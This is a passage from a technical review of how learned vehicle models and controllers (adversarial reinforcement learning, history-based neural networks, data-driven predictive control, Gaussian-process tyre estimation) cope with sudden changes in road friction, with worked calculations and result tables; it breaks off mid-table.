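Only the comparison between the first two rows isolates the effect of the adversary, which reduced the error by 19%. The rest of the improvement comes from memory and better image processing. The snow hid lane markings as well as reducing grip, so part of every error may come from misjudging the lane's position. Aghdasian and colleagues don't report results for the same routes at normal friction, which would have helped separate the two causes.

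This was a mild test of slippery roads, since friction fell only from 0.6 in training to 0.5 in testing, a drop of one sixth. The study describes 0.5 as typical of ice or compacted snow, but in the figures given earlier it is the lower end of wet asphalt, while hard-packed snow has about 0.2 and ice about 0.1. On the 80 m bend of the worked example, a car can drive at up to 19.8 m/s with μ = 0.5 but only 8.9 m/s with μ = 0.1. The study describes no change in friction during a simulated run, so this was another changed-friction test.

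In a small demonstration, a real robot car drove on a test track with patches of oil, so friction varied along the way. The researchers first adjusted the controllers using recordings of real driving. They report that AR-CADPG followed the path more steadily than AR-RDPG and recovered better from disturbances, but they give no measurements.

A more basic reason to doubt that this kind of training prepares a car for ice is that the adversary interferes with the commands but doesn't change the tyres' grip. If the policy commands an extra degree of steering, the front wheels turn by an extra 0.9 degrees, and the car turns more as long as the tyres are below their limit. The policy can therefore learn to overcome the adversary by steering harder. On ice, as in the worked example, steering harder doesn't make the car turn more once the tyres are at their limit.

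The same objection applies to the "control loss" scenario among CARLA's ready-made tests, where the car is supposed to lose control on a bad stretch of road and must return to its lane. The scenario imitates the loss of control by adding random noise to the steering and throttle commands, but leaves tyre friction unchanged. Passing it shows that a controller can recover from unexpected jolts on a road with normal grip, not that it can cope when the tyres reach their grip limit. To test that, the scenario would have to lower the friction itself, which CARLA allows, as Cai and colleagues' varied tyres show.

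### What robustness costs

Training for robustness can make driving worse. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) compared one ordinarily trained policy with four trained against adversaries that could disturb steering and acceleration by up to 20% of their maximum. The policies had to keep or change lanes on a straight, simulated road. The tests used unfamiliar disturbances and cars with slower steering or different axle positions, but did not vary friction. Most of the adversarially trained policies had both lower driving rewards and more collisions than the ordinary one.

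Ma and colleagues observed three causes. Some policies became too cautious, and others failed so badly early in training that they never recovered. The strongest disturbance was also nearly always the adversary's best choice, so the policies adapted to that one pattern and did poorly on others. One variant avoided these problems by giving the adversary a bonus for staying below its maximum strength and training each side against an average of the other's past behaviour. The resulting policy was safer than the ordinary one and earned only slightly less driving reward.

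With friction, the extra caution follows from simple arithmetic. Take the 80 m bend again and assume that the policy can't tell in advance whether it is icy. It can drive at 12.5 m/s, which is safe at μ = 0.2, or at 26.6 m/s, the limit at μ = 0.9. Any speed in between still ends in a crash on ice, so only these two choices matter. Let the reward be the speed in metres per second, let a crash cost C, and let p be the share of bends with ice. Driving slowly is better when

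12.5 > (1 − p) × 26.6 − p × C

If the penalty for a crash is 100, the policy should drive slowly everywhere once more than 11% of bends are icy; with a penalty of 1,000, the threshold falls to 1.4%. Training with ice on half the roads will therefore produce a car that drives slowly round dry bends. If ice is as rare in training as it is in reality, the policy gets little practice on it. The range and frequencies chosen in step 1 of domain randomisation thus partly determine how slowly the car drives on good roads.

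Some researchers reply that a policy needn't be ready for every surface if it can adapt to the one it is on. In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues, 2025), a physical one-tenth-scale car learned directly on the track, with all computation on board. A conventional controller drove the car, and the policy learned to add limited corrections to the controller's steering and speed. The best lap improved from 10.41 to 9.26 s on tyres with a friction coefficient of about 1.01, and from 12.93 to 12.23 s on more slippery tyres with a coefficient of about 0.75. Each training session lasted 20 to 33 minutes and needed no more than one battery charge.

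But training started from scratch for each type of tyre, and Hildisch and colleagues report no test of a policy on the other type without retraining. They did test three trained policies on a new track without retraining, and two left the track so often that the researchers stopped the runs. After about 20 more minutes of practice, all three drove reliably, and none crossed the track boundary more than twice before completing 20 clean laps.

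Twenty minutes of training is quick for reinforcement learning. When an update to Gran Turismo Sport changed the physics of the car in April 2020, Fuchs and colleagues' method needed five days of training to reach its new best lap. A road car travelling at 20 m/s crosses a 10 m patch of ice in half a second. Retraining can prepare the car's controller for winter tyres or a week of snow, but the weights have to stay fixed during a sudden change in friction. The controller can then adapt only if it has already learned to infer grip from the last moments of driving.

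## Stanford's neural network model for dry road and snow

Spielberg, Brown and colleagues (2019) at Stanford University trained a neural network to predict a car's motion, using data from dry road and snow, in *Neural Network Vehicle Models for High-Performance Automated Driving*. The network infers grip from a short history of the car's states and commands, without being given the friction coefficient μ. In *Neural Network Model Predictive Motion Control Applied to Automated Driving*, Spielberg, Brown and Gerdes (2022) then used a neural vehicle model for MPC with unknown friction.

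### Recent motion in place of a friction value

A car turning at 10° per second with its front wheels at a certain angle could be on dry road and have just begun to turn, or on snow and already turning as fast as its tyres allow. The last few measurements can show which. If the yaw rate was 4, 6 and 8° per second in the previous three steps, the turn is still building up. If it stayed at 10° per second while the steering angle kept growing, the front tyres have probably reached their limit.

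According to the magazine Cosmos, in *neural networks stop autonomous cars spinning out*, the Stanford network has two layers and receives the current measurements together with those from three previous time steps. Its inputs are the states and commands of a simple physical vehicle model, quantities such as yaw rate and steering angle. A model of this kind has the general form

x_next = x₀ + F(x₀, u₀, x₋₁, u₋₁, x₋₂, u₋₂, x₋₃, u₋₃)

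where x is the car's state, u is the command, the subscripts count time steps back from the present, and F is the network. The history takes the place that μ had in the earlier formula for the car's motion. Nobody has to label the recordings with friction values either. In training, the network only has to predict the recorded motion, and its error falls if it uses the history to tell the surfaces apart.

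The Stanford News article *Stanford autonomous car learns to handle unknown conditions* reports that the training data combined 200,000 simulated trajectories from a physics-based model with recordings from real cars at Thunderhill Raceway in California and an icy test track near the Arctic Circle. Spielberg and colleagues later released code and data, but the description of the release mentions model-training recordings only from a high-friction surface, so outside researchers can check the dry-road results more easily than the snow results.

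### On the racetrack and on ice

The 2019 controller has two parts. A feedforward part uses a vehicle model to calculate the steering that should keep the car on its path, and a feedback part corrects the steering when the car strays from that path. The vehicle model could be either a physical model or the neural network, so the researchers could compare the two in the same controller.

According to Stanford News, the car that competed with a champion amateur racing driver was an Audi TTS using the physics-based controller, and the two had comparable lap times over ten trials at Thunderhill. The neural network controlled a different car, a Volkswagen GTI, and was compared with the physical model. Cosmos, however, credits the neural-network approach with more than matching the driver.

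Reports of the test result differ slightly. Stanford News says the GTI performed similarly with both models, but the paper, as quoted by Cosmos, says the network achieved "better performance". Spielberg's slides in *Leveraging ML for Vehicle Control in Academia and Industry* (2022) also say the network followed the path better. Even matching the other model would be a good result, since the network had no explicit information about the friction. But the test took place on a dry racetrack, so it couldn't show whether the network would recognise snow.

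The evidence that history helps comes from predictions. On data from each surface, the network predicted the car's motion better than the physical model did. The physical model did worst on the combined data, for which Spielberg gave it one average set of parameters. If μ is 0.9 on dry road and 0.3 on snow, for example, a model with μ = 0.6 overestimates the available grip on snow by a factor of two and underestimates it on dry road by a third. This result demonstrates the benefit of history, but only against a weak baseline, because an engineer would normally give the physical model different parameters for each surface.

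In the later work with MPC, Spielberg made a fairer comparison between the network and a well-tuned physical model whose parameters suited the track in use. The network did about as well as the physical model on the high-friction track and better on the low-friction one. MPC can accept a small error now to prevent a larger one later, which feedforward and feedback control has limited ability to do, as Spielberg explains in his thesis, *Leveraging learning for vehicle control at the limits of handling* (2021).

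In a final test on ice, with higher speeds and more variation in friction and curvature, tracking accuracy was within 20 cm, according to the slides. This test came closest to a sudden change in friction, but the slides do not give the friction values or the distances over which they changed. They describe the high-friction and low-friction tests separately and mention no run from dry asphalt onto snow or ice. Stanford News reported that the network did particularly well in simulated scenarios that "mixed" high and low friction. Judging by the slides, this probably refers to the combined data, not to a road whose surface changes.

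### Gaps in the training data

The Stanford researchers warn that the network does not perform well in conditions outside its training data. The controller may also have no indication when this happens. According to Spielberg's thesis, the network predicts the car's motion with complete certainty whether or not the training data cover the situation, and MPC relies on the prediction equally in both cases.

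His remedy was to train a network to predict how uncertain the vehicle model is, so that MPC can avoid manoeuvres with high uncertainty. This works when the controller has a safer manoeuvre to choose, but ice in the middle of a bend can put the car into an unfamiliar state whichever manoeuvre the controller had planned.

*Neural Network Tire Force Modeling for Automated Drifting* (Broadbent, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reports a later Stanford experiment on the effects of limited data. A full-size Toyota Supra drifted round a circle of 15 m radius with a sideslip angle of 40°, while a small network predicted the sideways force of the front tyres from current measurements only. Once the car was drifting steadily, its mean errors in speed, sideslip and distance from the path were 41%, 46% and 55% lower than with a physical tyre model. But while the car was entering the drift, the errors in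 speed and sideslip were 49% and 31% higher.

The network had trained on about 30 minutes of driving, and less than 5% of it showed the start of a drift. Broadbent and colleagues think this imbalance may explain the result, though a delay in the estimated tyre forces could also have contributed. The moments just after a friction jump can be similarly rare in training data, as in the worked example.

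### Testing friction values left out of training

In *Smooth Model Predictive Path Integral Control without Smoothing* (2021), Kim, Park and colleagues at South Korea's Agency for Defense Development used a similar history-based network in a simulator, where they could set the friction exactly. They simulated a Volvo XC90 on a 1,016 m track modelled on a real kart circuit and recorded 70 minutes of manual driving at seven friction values from 0.4 to 1.0. The network received the forward speed, sideways speed, yaw rate, steering command and desired speed from several recent time steps. *TOAST* (2022), a related paper, uses a history of four steps. With the same history length, this network would have 20 inputs and hidden layers of 40, 80, 120 and 40 units. *TOAST* explains that past velocities are useful because they contain information about accelerations, which help to predict how a sliding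 car will move.

For validation, the researchers gave the six corners friction values from 0.95 down to 0.45, none of which occurred in training. The rest of the track had a friction value of 0.8. The typical error per prediction was 0.014 m/s in sideways speed and 0.7° per second in yaw rate. Both errors were smaller than on test data from the original surfaces, possibly because those data also included deliberate slides and random manoeuvres.

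This is weak evidence of generalisation, because every new value lay halfway between two training values. For example, the corner with μ = 0.45 falls between 0.4 and 0.5. The network was not tested at 0.2, the value in the worked example.

The validation lap included sudden friction changes at the corners, but the average error is a poor measure of how well the model handled them. The model's inputs cover four steps at ten steps a second, so they mix two surfaces for about 0.3 s after each change. The twelve changes therefore account for less than 4 s of a lap that takes at least 91 s at the target speed of 40 km/h. The largest single errors are more useful because they are taken over the whole lap, including those moments. They were 0.15 m/s in sideways speed and 8° per second in yaw rate. Errors of this size are tolerable over one 0.1 s step but can accumulate over the controller's four-second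 plan.

The typical error also indicates how hard the tyres must work before a history is enough to identify the surface. The next table compares the sideways acceleration on two surfaces, using the brush model and tyre stiffness from the worked example and the same slip angle at both axles.

| Slip angle | μ = 0.9 | μ = 0.2 | Difference in sideways speed after 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2° | 0.50 m/s² | 0.47 m/s² | 0.003 m/s |
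| 1° | 2.33 m/s² | 1.61 m/s² | 0.07 m/s |
| 3° | 5.68 m/s² | 1.96 m/s² | 0.37 m/s |

At a slip angle of 0.2°, the difference between dry road and snow is about a quarter of the network's typical error, so the surface would be hard to recognise. At 1°, the difference is five times the typical error.

Besides predicting well, a controller has to replan quickly. The controllers in this study used sampling-based MPC, which makes thousands of random changes to the previous plan, predicts the result of each and averages them, giving the best the most weight. If the car needs a very different plan, few samples come close to it. Three versions of an older sampling method failed by the third corner, where μ was 0.75, although they used the same network as the successful controllers. Kim and colleagues instead sampled how fast the commands should change, which produced smoother steering without slowing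 the response, and their controller completed all five laps.

### Tyre physics inside the network

Kim, Lee and Lee (2022), in *Physics Embedded Neural Network Vehicle Model and Applications in Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving*, built tyre physics into a network that also received four steps of history. A prediction runs as follows:

1. The network outputs nine numbers: the forward force on the car, and the four constants B, C, D and E of the Magic Formula for the front and rear tyres.
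2. The Magic Formula calculates the sideways tyre forces from these constants and the slip angles.
3. The equations of motion turn the forces into accelerations.
4. Multiplying the accelerations by 0.1 s and adding the result to the current state gives the next state.

Training adjusts the network so that the final state matches the recorded one, and it uses no measurements of tyre force. The fixed equations restrict the sideways forces to those that some tyre curve could produce. On friction values left out of training, the typical error in sideways speed was 0.013 m/s, against 0.027 m/s for an ordinary network with the same history. But the ordinary network of 2021 had an error of 0.014 m/s on a slightly different lap, so part of the advantage may come from a weaker baseline in the second study.

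The main practical benefit is that the controller can read the tyre forces inside the network. Kim and colleagues divided the sideways force at the rear, F, by the rear slip angle, α. A low value of F/α means that the tyres give little force for the amount they slip. The controller compares it with a threshold C_th and reduces the target speed when it falls below:

ΔC = max(0, C_th − F/α)

v_target = 40 km/h − w₁ log(w₂ΔC + w₃)

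The researchers chose the threshold and the constants w by experiment. They call ΔC an uncertainty, but it does not measure how reliable the network is. On an unfamiliar surface the network could overestimate the force, and the car would not slow down.

They also expect the measure to detect a slippery road at small slip angles, because they assume that lower friction makes a tyre less stiff even before it starts to saturate. In the brush calculation above, however, the stiffness is the same on both surfaces, and F/α differs by only 7% at 0.2°. How early the method would react on a real road therefore depends on how much friction affects the stiffness of real tyres.

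In the first test, the simulated car had to complete ten laps of a circle with a radius of 20 m. The lane was 16 m wide, and each run had one friction value. The table shows the number of laps completed and the typical distance from the centre line.

| μ | Ordinary network | Physics-embedded network | Physics-embedded network with speed reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10 laps, 0.75 m | 10 laps, 0.61 m | 10 laps, 0.34 m |
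| 0.50 | 5 laps, 2.58 m | 10 laps, 1.57 m | 10 laps, 0.34 m |
| 0.45 | 0 laps | 2 laps, 2.97 m | 10 laps, 1.62 m |
| 0.40 | 0 laps | 0 laps | 1 lap, 3.61 m |

Kim and colleagues attribute the failures at 0.40 to the low friction, but the cause may instead be the speed rule, which had been tuned by experiment. At this friction, a point mass can follow the circle at up to √(0.4 × 9.81 × 20) = 8.9 m/s, or 32 km/h. A real car would need to go somewhat slower, but it would have enough grip if the controller slowed it sufficiently. The training data also included the value 0.40.

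The second test, on a new 790 m track, included a true friction jump, with μ falling from 1.0 to 0.4 at the entry to a sharp corner. The controller without speed reduction steered hard, braked too little and failed to get round the corner. With speed reduction, the car slowed as F/α fell, accelerated on the grippier straights and completed ten laps. Both controllers used the same network, so better predictions cannot explain the difference.

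This is the clearest success with a sudden change in friction among these models that take recent history as input. The conditions were still much less demanding than black ice, since the car travelled at no more than about 40 km/h and μ never fell below the range of the training data. At that speed, four steps of history cover a little over 4 m of road, so the controller has time to detect the change and brake even in a short corner.

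### From legged robots to a small truck

A policy can use the same kind of history with a method called rapid motor adaptation. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, developed it for a four-legged robot and trained it in simulation in two stages. First, a walking policy learns by reinforcement learning while an encoder compresses 17 simulated properties, including friction and payload, into eight numbers that the policy receives. Then a second network, the adaptation module, learns to predict those eight numbers from the last half second of states and commands, so the real robot needs no friction measurement. The module is trained on runs in which the policy uses the module's own imperfect predictions, because data from perfect walking would contain too few mistakes. A car could use the same two stages, with its yaw rate, speeds and steering as the history. But the robot's training reward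 counted forward speed only up to 0.35 m/s. At that speed the robot travels 18 cm in half a second, while the car in the worked example travels 10 m.

*Adapting Generalist Vehicle Models for High-Speed MPC Across Terrains* (Rana, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, 2026) describes OptCar, a system with a comparable history encoder in its vehicle model for a one-fifth-scale truck. OptCar compresses the last five seconds of driving into a vector of 64 numbers, which adjusts every layer of the network that predicts the truck's motion. MPC compares 600 possible command sequences about 37 times a second. The researchers first trained the network on about two million short simulated drives, then adapted it to the truck with about five minutes of real driving on each of four surfaces, plus simulated drives with more tyre slip.

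The truck had to follow a figure-eight course. At 2 m/s on road and wet grass, every model kept the average error below 2 cm, including a physical model fitted to the terrain. At 6 m/s, where the tyres slipped much more, the differences were large:

| Model | Road | Wet grass on a slope |
|---|---|---|
| Physical model fitted to the terrain | 0.56 m | 1.36 m |
| OptCar trained only on 30 minutes of real road driving | 0.09 m | 1.15 m |
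| OptCar adapted with data from four surfaces | 0.11 m | 0.63 m |

The road specialist was slightly better on the road but much worse on wet grass, so a model with a history encoder still needs training data from different surfaces. On a course that mixed vegetation and dirt, the adapted model's error was 0.35 m, compared with 0.82 m for the physical model. The adapted model's five-second history covers 30 m of driving at 6 m/s, so old measurements could delay its response to a sudden change in friction, as in the worked example.

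## Predicting from recordings of two surfaces

The Stanford network learns from its recordings once, and the car then drives with the resulting weights. In data-driven predictive control, the controller keeps the recordings and searches them during the drive for moments that resemble the last moments of driving. It then combines what happened next in those recordings into a prediction. *Data-Driven Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Racing under Varying Friction* (Beerwerth, Tischbein and Alrifaee, 2026) tested this with mixed recordings from a grippy and a slippery surface. The controller had no information about which surface each recording came from.

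### A prediction from weighted recordings

*Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Coulson, Lygeros and Dörfler, 2018) developed the method for linear systems, in which the responses to two commands add up. Any weighted sum of recorded runs of such a system is also a possible run, and if the recorded commands are varied enough, these sums can reproduce every possible short run. A long enough stretch of recent commands and measurements also determines the system's hidden state, so each further sequence of commands has only one possible result.

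A car's dynamics are nonlinear because the tyre force stops growing as slip increases. Weighted sums of recordings are still good approximations if the recordings all resemble the present situation. But the theory also assumes that the dynamics stay fixed, and they change with the friction coefficient μ.

Beerwerth and colleagues' controller works as follows:

1. Before the drive, a program cuts the recordings into short, overlapping segments, each with a past part and a future part.
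2. During the drive, the controller compares every segment with the car's last few commands and measurements and with the path it should follow next. It keeps the 300 closest segments, a selection method that Beerwerth and Alrifaee introduced in *Less is More* (2025).
3. An optimiser gives each segment a weight, so that the weighted sum of the past parts comes close to the car's own recent past.
4. The same weights, applied to the future parts, give a sequence of commands and the motion that should result. The optimiser adjusts the weights until this motion follows the desired path as closely as possible.
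5. The car carries out the first command, and the controller returns to step 2.

For segment j, write pⱼ for the past commands and measurements, uⱼ for the future commands and yⱼ for the future motion. Without a subscript, the same letters stand for the car's own recent past, its planned commands and its predicted motion. The weights gⱼ must satisfy

Σ gⱼpⱼ = p + σ

Σ gⱼuⱼ = u

Σ gⱼyⱼ = y

Σ gⱼ = 1

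where σ is the remaining mismatch with the recent past. The optimiser minimises

tracking error + control effort + λ_g Σ gⱼ² + λ_σ‖σ‖²

where the constants λ_g and λ_σ set the penalties for large weights and for a poor match.

An invented example uses only two recorded segments, one on dry road and one on ice, both at the same speed and steering angle. The car's yaw rate is 14° per second on the dry road and 6° on the ice. When both drivers steer a little further, the yaw rate rises to 18° per second on the dry road but stays at 6° on the ice. A third car, with the same initial speed and steering angle, has a yaw rate of 12° per second, which is matched by weighting the dry segment 0.75 and the icy one 0.25 (0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 6 = 12). If the third car also steers further, the same weights give a predicted yaw rate of 0.75 × 18 + 0.25 × 6 = 15° per second, without using the value of μ.

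With hundreds of segments, many combinations fit the recent past, and the penalty on large weights helps choose between them. Suppose the car is turning at 14° per second on dry road. Two icy segments with yaw rates of 4° and 6° per second can reproduce this, but only with weights of −4 and 5, whose squares sum to 41. Two dry segments at 13° and 15° per second need weights of 0.5 each, whose squares sum to 0.5. The optimiser therefore relies mainly on the dry recordings, although nobody has labelled them as dry.

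### When the recent past is not enough

Beerwerth and colleagues distinguish three situations. In separation, the recent past reveals the friction, for example because the car is already cornering hard. Recordings from the wrong surface then fit badly or need large weights, so they have less influence, though the penalties never exclude them completely. In benign mixing, friction makes no difference to the motion, as on a straight or in a gentle bend, so combining recordings from both surfaces does no harm. In misattribution, which is the dangerous situation, the recent past fits both surfaces, but the same commands will lead to different motion on each.

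Misattribution occurs at the start of a manoeuvre because straight driving looks much the same on any surface. Suppose the two invented segments both begin on a straight, with a yaw rate of zero, and continue into a bend at 14° per second on dry road and 6° per second on ice. Any two weights that add up to one fit the past equally well. The penalty on large weights makes them equal, so the controller predicts a yaw rate of 10° per second, which is too low for dry road and much higher than the car can reach on ice.

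Just after a friction jump, a car's recent motion can mislead the controller. If the car has been turning at 14° per second on dry road and has just reached the ice, that motion fits the dry segment perfectly. The controller then predicts that more steering will raise the yaw rate to 18° per second, but the ice allows only 6°.

Every method that infers friction from history has this problem, including the Stanford network and the adaptation module for legged robots. If the history and the planned commands are the same on both surfaces, the method must make the same prediction ŷ for both. With y_dry and y_ice as the true outcomes,

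|ŷ − y_dry| + |ŷ − y_ice| ≥ |y_dry − y_ice|

so on at least one surface, the error is half the difference or more. In the bend of the worked example, a car on ice is 1.5 m further out after one second than a car on dry road. A prediction made before the history differs must therefore be wrong by at least 0.75 m on one of the two. More training data or a larger network can't reduce this error.

Once the responses do differ, the length of the history matters. The controller in *LLA-MPC* compares the last 0.2 s of driving with the predictions of up to 20,000 physical vehicle models and uses the model that fits best. With a shorter window, it would react faster to a change but be more sensitive to noise.

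### The right, the wrong and the mixed recordings

To measure prediction accuracy, Beerwerth and colleagues simulated a full-size car for 1,000 s each at μ = 0.5 and μ = 1.1, with random steering and speed targets. They used 80% of each data set as recordings and the rest for testing. The controller received the last ten 100 ms steps and predicted the next ten. The table shows the median of the typical position error over the predicted second.

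| Recordings available | Test at μ = 0.5 | Test at μ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same friction as the test | 12.7 cm | 23.6 cm |
| Both frictions, mixed | 18.8 cm | 24.6 cm |
| The other friction only | 42.5 cm | 51.7 cm |

With mixed recordings, the error stayed within 1.5 times that of the matching ones, while the wrong recordings raised it by a factor of 2.2 to 3.4. Selecting similar segments contributed little, as typically 55% of the selected segments came from the right surface, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Most of the effect came from the weights. By a measure based on squared size, segments from the right surface accounted for 83% of the weighted combination at μ = 0.5 and 92% at μ = 1.1. This requires the two penalties to be reasonably balanced. If the penalty on large weights is negligible, the controller no longer favours the right surface.

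Mixing the recordings increased the error by 48% on the slippery surface but by only 4% on the grippy one. Beerwerth and colleagues found that recordings from μ = 1.1 could imitate driving at μ = 0.5 with fairly small weights, while the reverse required much larger ones. This is plausible, since a car can turn gently on either surface but can turn hard only on the grippy one. The method therefore detects missing grip less reliably than extra grip, even though missing grip is more dangerous.

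The test also made the surfaces unusually easy to tell apart. The vehicle used over 70% of the available grip in more than half of the recorded moments, which is rare in everyday driving, and friction stayed constant throughout each run.

### Laps through three friction zones

A second simulation did include friction jumps. The track had zones with μ = 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1, but the recordings came only from surfaces with μ = 0.5 and 1.1. Over 30 laps, the controller using the mixed recordings had a median distance of 13.7 cm from the racing line, compared with 13.3 cm for an MPC with a physical vehicle model.

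The physical model had the true vehicle parameters except for its main tyre constants, which the researchers set halfway between values fitted at 0.5 and 1.1. It did not adapt during the lap. A similar result therefore shows that the controller with recordings can match a decent controller that uses one compromise setting for all three surfaces, but not that it adapted well.

Tracking error is also a poor guide to whether a controller has recognised the surface. In the zone with μ = 0.5, the controller that had only recordings from the wrong surface stayed closest to the racing line, although its error in predicting the next position was about three times that of the controller with matching recordings. All the versions cut the two sharp corners, but this one overestimated the grip, so it expected the car to move further inside than it did and cut them less.

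For each moment, Beerwerth and colleagues calculated one prediction from the slippery recordings and one from the grippy ones, then found the mixture of the two closest to the controller's actual prediction. They converted this mixture into an "implied friction", where 0.5 means a purely slippery prediction, 1.1 a purely grippy one and 0.8 an even mixture. On the parts of the track where the two predictions differed most, the implied friction was 0.96 in the grippy zone and 0.77 in the slippery zone. Even there, the controller's prediction in the slippery zone was only 55% slippery and 45% grippy.

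The largest differences from the predictions with matching recordings occurred at the start of manoeuvres and at the boundaries between zones. Beerwerth and colleagues expect such errors to be brief but give no duration. The history window provides a rough scale. On these laps it contained five steps of 100 ms, and the reference speed was at most 20 m/s, so the window covers up to

5 × 0.1 s × 20 m/s = 10 m

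of road. The ice patch in the worked example is exactly that long. A car with this controller would reach the end of the patch just as the last dry-road measurements left its window. With the ten-step window of the prediction test, the distance is 20 m. These distances are not strict limits, because a strong response to the new surface can shift the weights earlier. The error can also return much later. If the car crosses the boundary on a straight, the window soon contains only the new surface but still doesn't reveal its friction, and the controller misjudges the grip when the next corner begins.

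The friction jumps on this track were also mild. For 95% of its time in the grippiest zone, the car used no more than 38% of the available grip, a force of 0.42 times its weight. Even the surface with μ = 0.5 can supply that force. The car therefore nearly always had enough grip when it entered a slippery zone, unlike the car in the worked example.

The recordings must also cover the speeds and curves that the car will encounter. On a simulated Nürburgring that was new to the controller, the car's typical distance from the racing line was 8.8 cm at speeds up to 20 m/s, compared with 6.7 cm for the physical model. The largest error came at a hairpin twice as tight as any recorded curve. When the researchers removed the speed limit, 68% of the planned speeds were higher than any in the recordings, and the controller failed.

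### Small cars with two sets of tyres

The physical experiments used 1:18 scale cars on a 12 m course. To lower the friction, the researchers covered the rubber tyres with a smooth film. Each controller drove three runs of five laps on each set of tyres.

| Recordings available | Low-friction tyres | High-friction tyres |
|---|---|---|
| Same tyres | 1.5 cm, 9.51 s per lap | 1.1 cm, 9.84 s per lap |
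| Both sets of tyres, mixed | 1.6 cm, 9.62 s per lap | 0.9 cm, 10.17 s per lap |
| Other tyres only | 3.0 cm, 9.30 s per lap | 0.7 cm, 10.35 s per lap |

On the low-friction tyres, the wrong recordings doubled the median distance from the racing line, while the mixed ones barely changed it. On the high-friction tyres, the wrong recordings gave the smallest error, partly because the car drove about 5% more slowly. These results on real hardware support the simulated comparison between mixed and matching data. However, each run used a single set of tyres, so the experiment tested changed friction but did not measure the delay after a friction jump.

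### Recordings of the change itself

Mixed recordings can also fail because they contain no example of the transition. Kopp and Borrelli (2024), in *Data-Driven Multi-Modal Learning Model Predictive Control*, simulated a car whose controller used recordings of whole laps at μ = 0.9 and whole laps at μ = 0.6. They then lowered the friction to 0.6 on a quarter of an otherwise grippy track. The car left the track when the controller selected recordings only by the car's current state, such as its speed and yaw rate, but stayed on when the controller also compared the planned command and the expected next state, which carry information about how the car responds.

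Kopp and Borrelli point out that the recorded low-friction laps lacked the states of a car arriving from a high-friction road. After the first lap, the controller could add those states to its recordings. Its driving settled after 15 laps, compared with 28 for an older controller that started from scratch on the mixed track.

A controller can also add recordings during a run. In *RoKON*, Sharma, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm pushing a block across surfaces with μ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.25. The controller started with recordings from only the first surface. When the recordings stayed fixed, the block slowed down on the second surface and never reached the third. The full method added recordings whenever its predictions were noticeably wrong, and the block crossed all three surfaces. It also had to protect some of the original recordings from deletion. Without those recordings,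 the speed error was about four times as large on the third surface, where friction is close to that of the first.

At its target speed of 2 cm/s, the block would spend 20 s on each surface and supply more than 600 new measurements. A car that crosses a 10 m ice patch at 20 m/s would supply five measurements at Beerwerth and colleagues' time step.

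## Learning the tyre curve while driving

A controller needs fewer measurements if it already has the equations of motion and only has to learn the tyre curve, which relates slip angle to sideways force. When a car drives from asphalt onto snow, this curve changes but the car's mass and wheelbase stay the same. Vaskov and colleagues at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories designed a controller that relearns the curve during the drive. Its estimator uses wheel speeds, steering angle, sideways acceleration and yaw rate, all of which production cars measure.

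### A curve with its own uncertainty

The tyre curve is modelled as a Gaussian process, a method that estimates an unknown curve from noisy measurements and calculates how uncertain the estimate is at every point. It starts with an expected curve m(α), a typical deviation σ_f from that curve, and a rule for how similar the deviations at two slip angles are likely to be. A common rule is

k(α, α′) = σ_f² exp(−(α − α′)² / 2ℓ²)

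where ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. After one measurement y₁ at slip angle α₁, with noise σ_n, the new estimate and its variance are

estimate = m(α) + [k(α, α₁) / (σ_f² + σ_n²)] × (y₁ − m(α₁))

variance = σ_f² − k(α, α₁)² / (σ_f² + σ_n²)

Suppose the controller expects the dry-road curve, on which the tyre from the worked example produces a force of 0.24 times its load at a slip angle of 1° and 0.58 times at 3°. The road actually has μ = 0.2, and the car measures 0.16 at 1°. With σ_f = 0.3, σ_n = 0.05 and ℓ = 2°, the estimate at 1° drops to 0.16, with an uncertainty of 0.05. At 3° it drops only to 0.53, although the true value is 0.20. The uncertainty there is still 0.24, which the controller can use as a sign that the estimate may be badly wrong.

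The exact calculation becomes too slow for a car's computer when there are many measurements, so Vaskov and colleagues approximate the curve by a weighted sum of a few sine waves. They use only waves that are zero at zero slip and have equal and opposite values for left and right turns. The estimator then has to learn only the weights and their uncertainties.

Each measurement also needs a slip angle to go with it. The slip angle depends on the car's sideways speed, which production sensors don't measure, and calculating that speed requires the unknown tyre forces. A particle filter estimates both together. In the simulations it kept 100 guesses, called particles, each with its own sideways speed, yaw rate and tyre curve. One cycle, repeated 100 times a second, works roughly like this:

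1. Each particle predicts the car's next motion from its own tyre curve, with some random variation.
2. The filter compares the predictions with the measured sideways acceleration and yaw rate, and gives more weight to particles that fit well.
3. Each particle updates its tyre curve, using the slip angle that follows from its own sideways speed.
4. The filter passes a mean curve and its uncertainty to the controller, either from the best particle or as a weighted average.

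### How uncertainty tightens the limits

The controller uses MPC. It predicts the car's path with the mean tyre curve, and also predicts how far the car may stray from that path:

P_next = F P Fᵀ + G Σ Gᵀ

P is the uncertainty of the predicted state, and Σ is the uncertainty of the tyre curve. F describes how strongly small errors in the state affect the next state, and G describes the same for small errors in friction.

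Each limit then gets a safety margin. If a quantity c must stay at or below zero, the controller requires

c + νσ_c ≤ 0

where σ_c is the predicted uncertainty of c. For a 95% chance of keeping the limit, ν is 1.645 if the errors follow a normal distribution. Take a car with 0.85 m to spare on each side of its lane, whose predicted position is uncertain by 0.3 m. The margin is 0.49 m, so the controller may plan to stray only 0.36 m from the centre. The same rule applies to slip angles. A plan that uses slip angles the car hasn't yet experienced has a larger Σ, and so needs larger margins.

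The 95% design target is not guaranteed. A value of ν that holds for any distribution of errors is 4.36, which would require a margin of 1.31 m, more than the lane has. The controller is also allowed to exceed its limits, with a large penalty, because otherwise the optimiser might find no plan.

This MPC works with any friction estimator that supplies a mean and an uncertainty estimate. Diffusion models, which generate many plausible versions of a tyre's behaviour, could also provide the uncertainty estimate.

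### From asphalt to snow and back

In the main simulations, Vaskov and colleagues ran the nine double lane changes on asphalt and snow 200 times at each of two speeds, varying the tyre values by up to 10% on asphalt and 20% on snow. They also tested a simpler estimator that learns only the tyre's stiffness, by fitting a straight line through the origin. The cost in the table combines deviations from the desired motion with control effort.

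| Controller | Mean cost at 19 m/s | Mean cost at 22 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Full tyre curve, with uncertainty | 0.94 | 2.19 |
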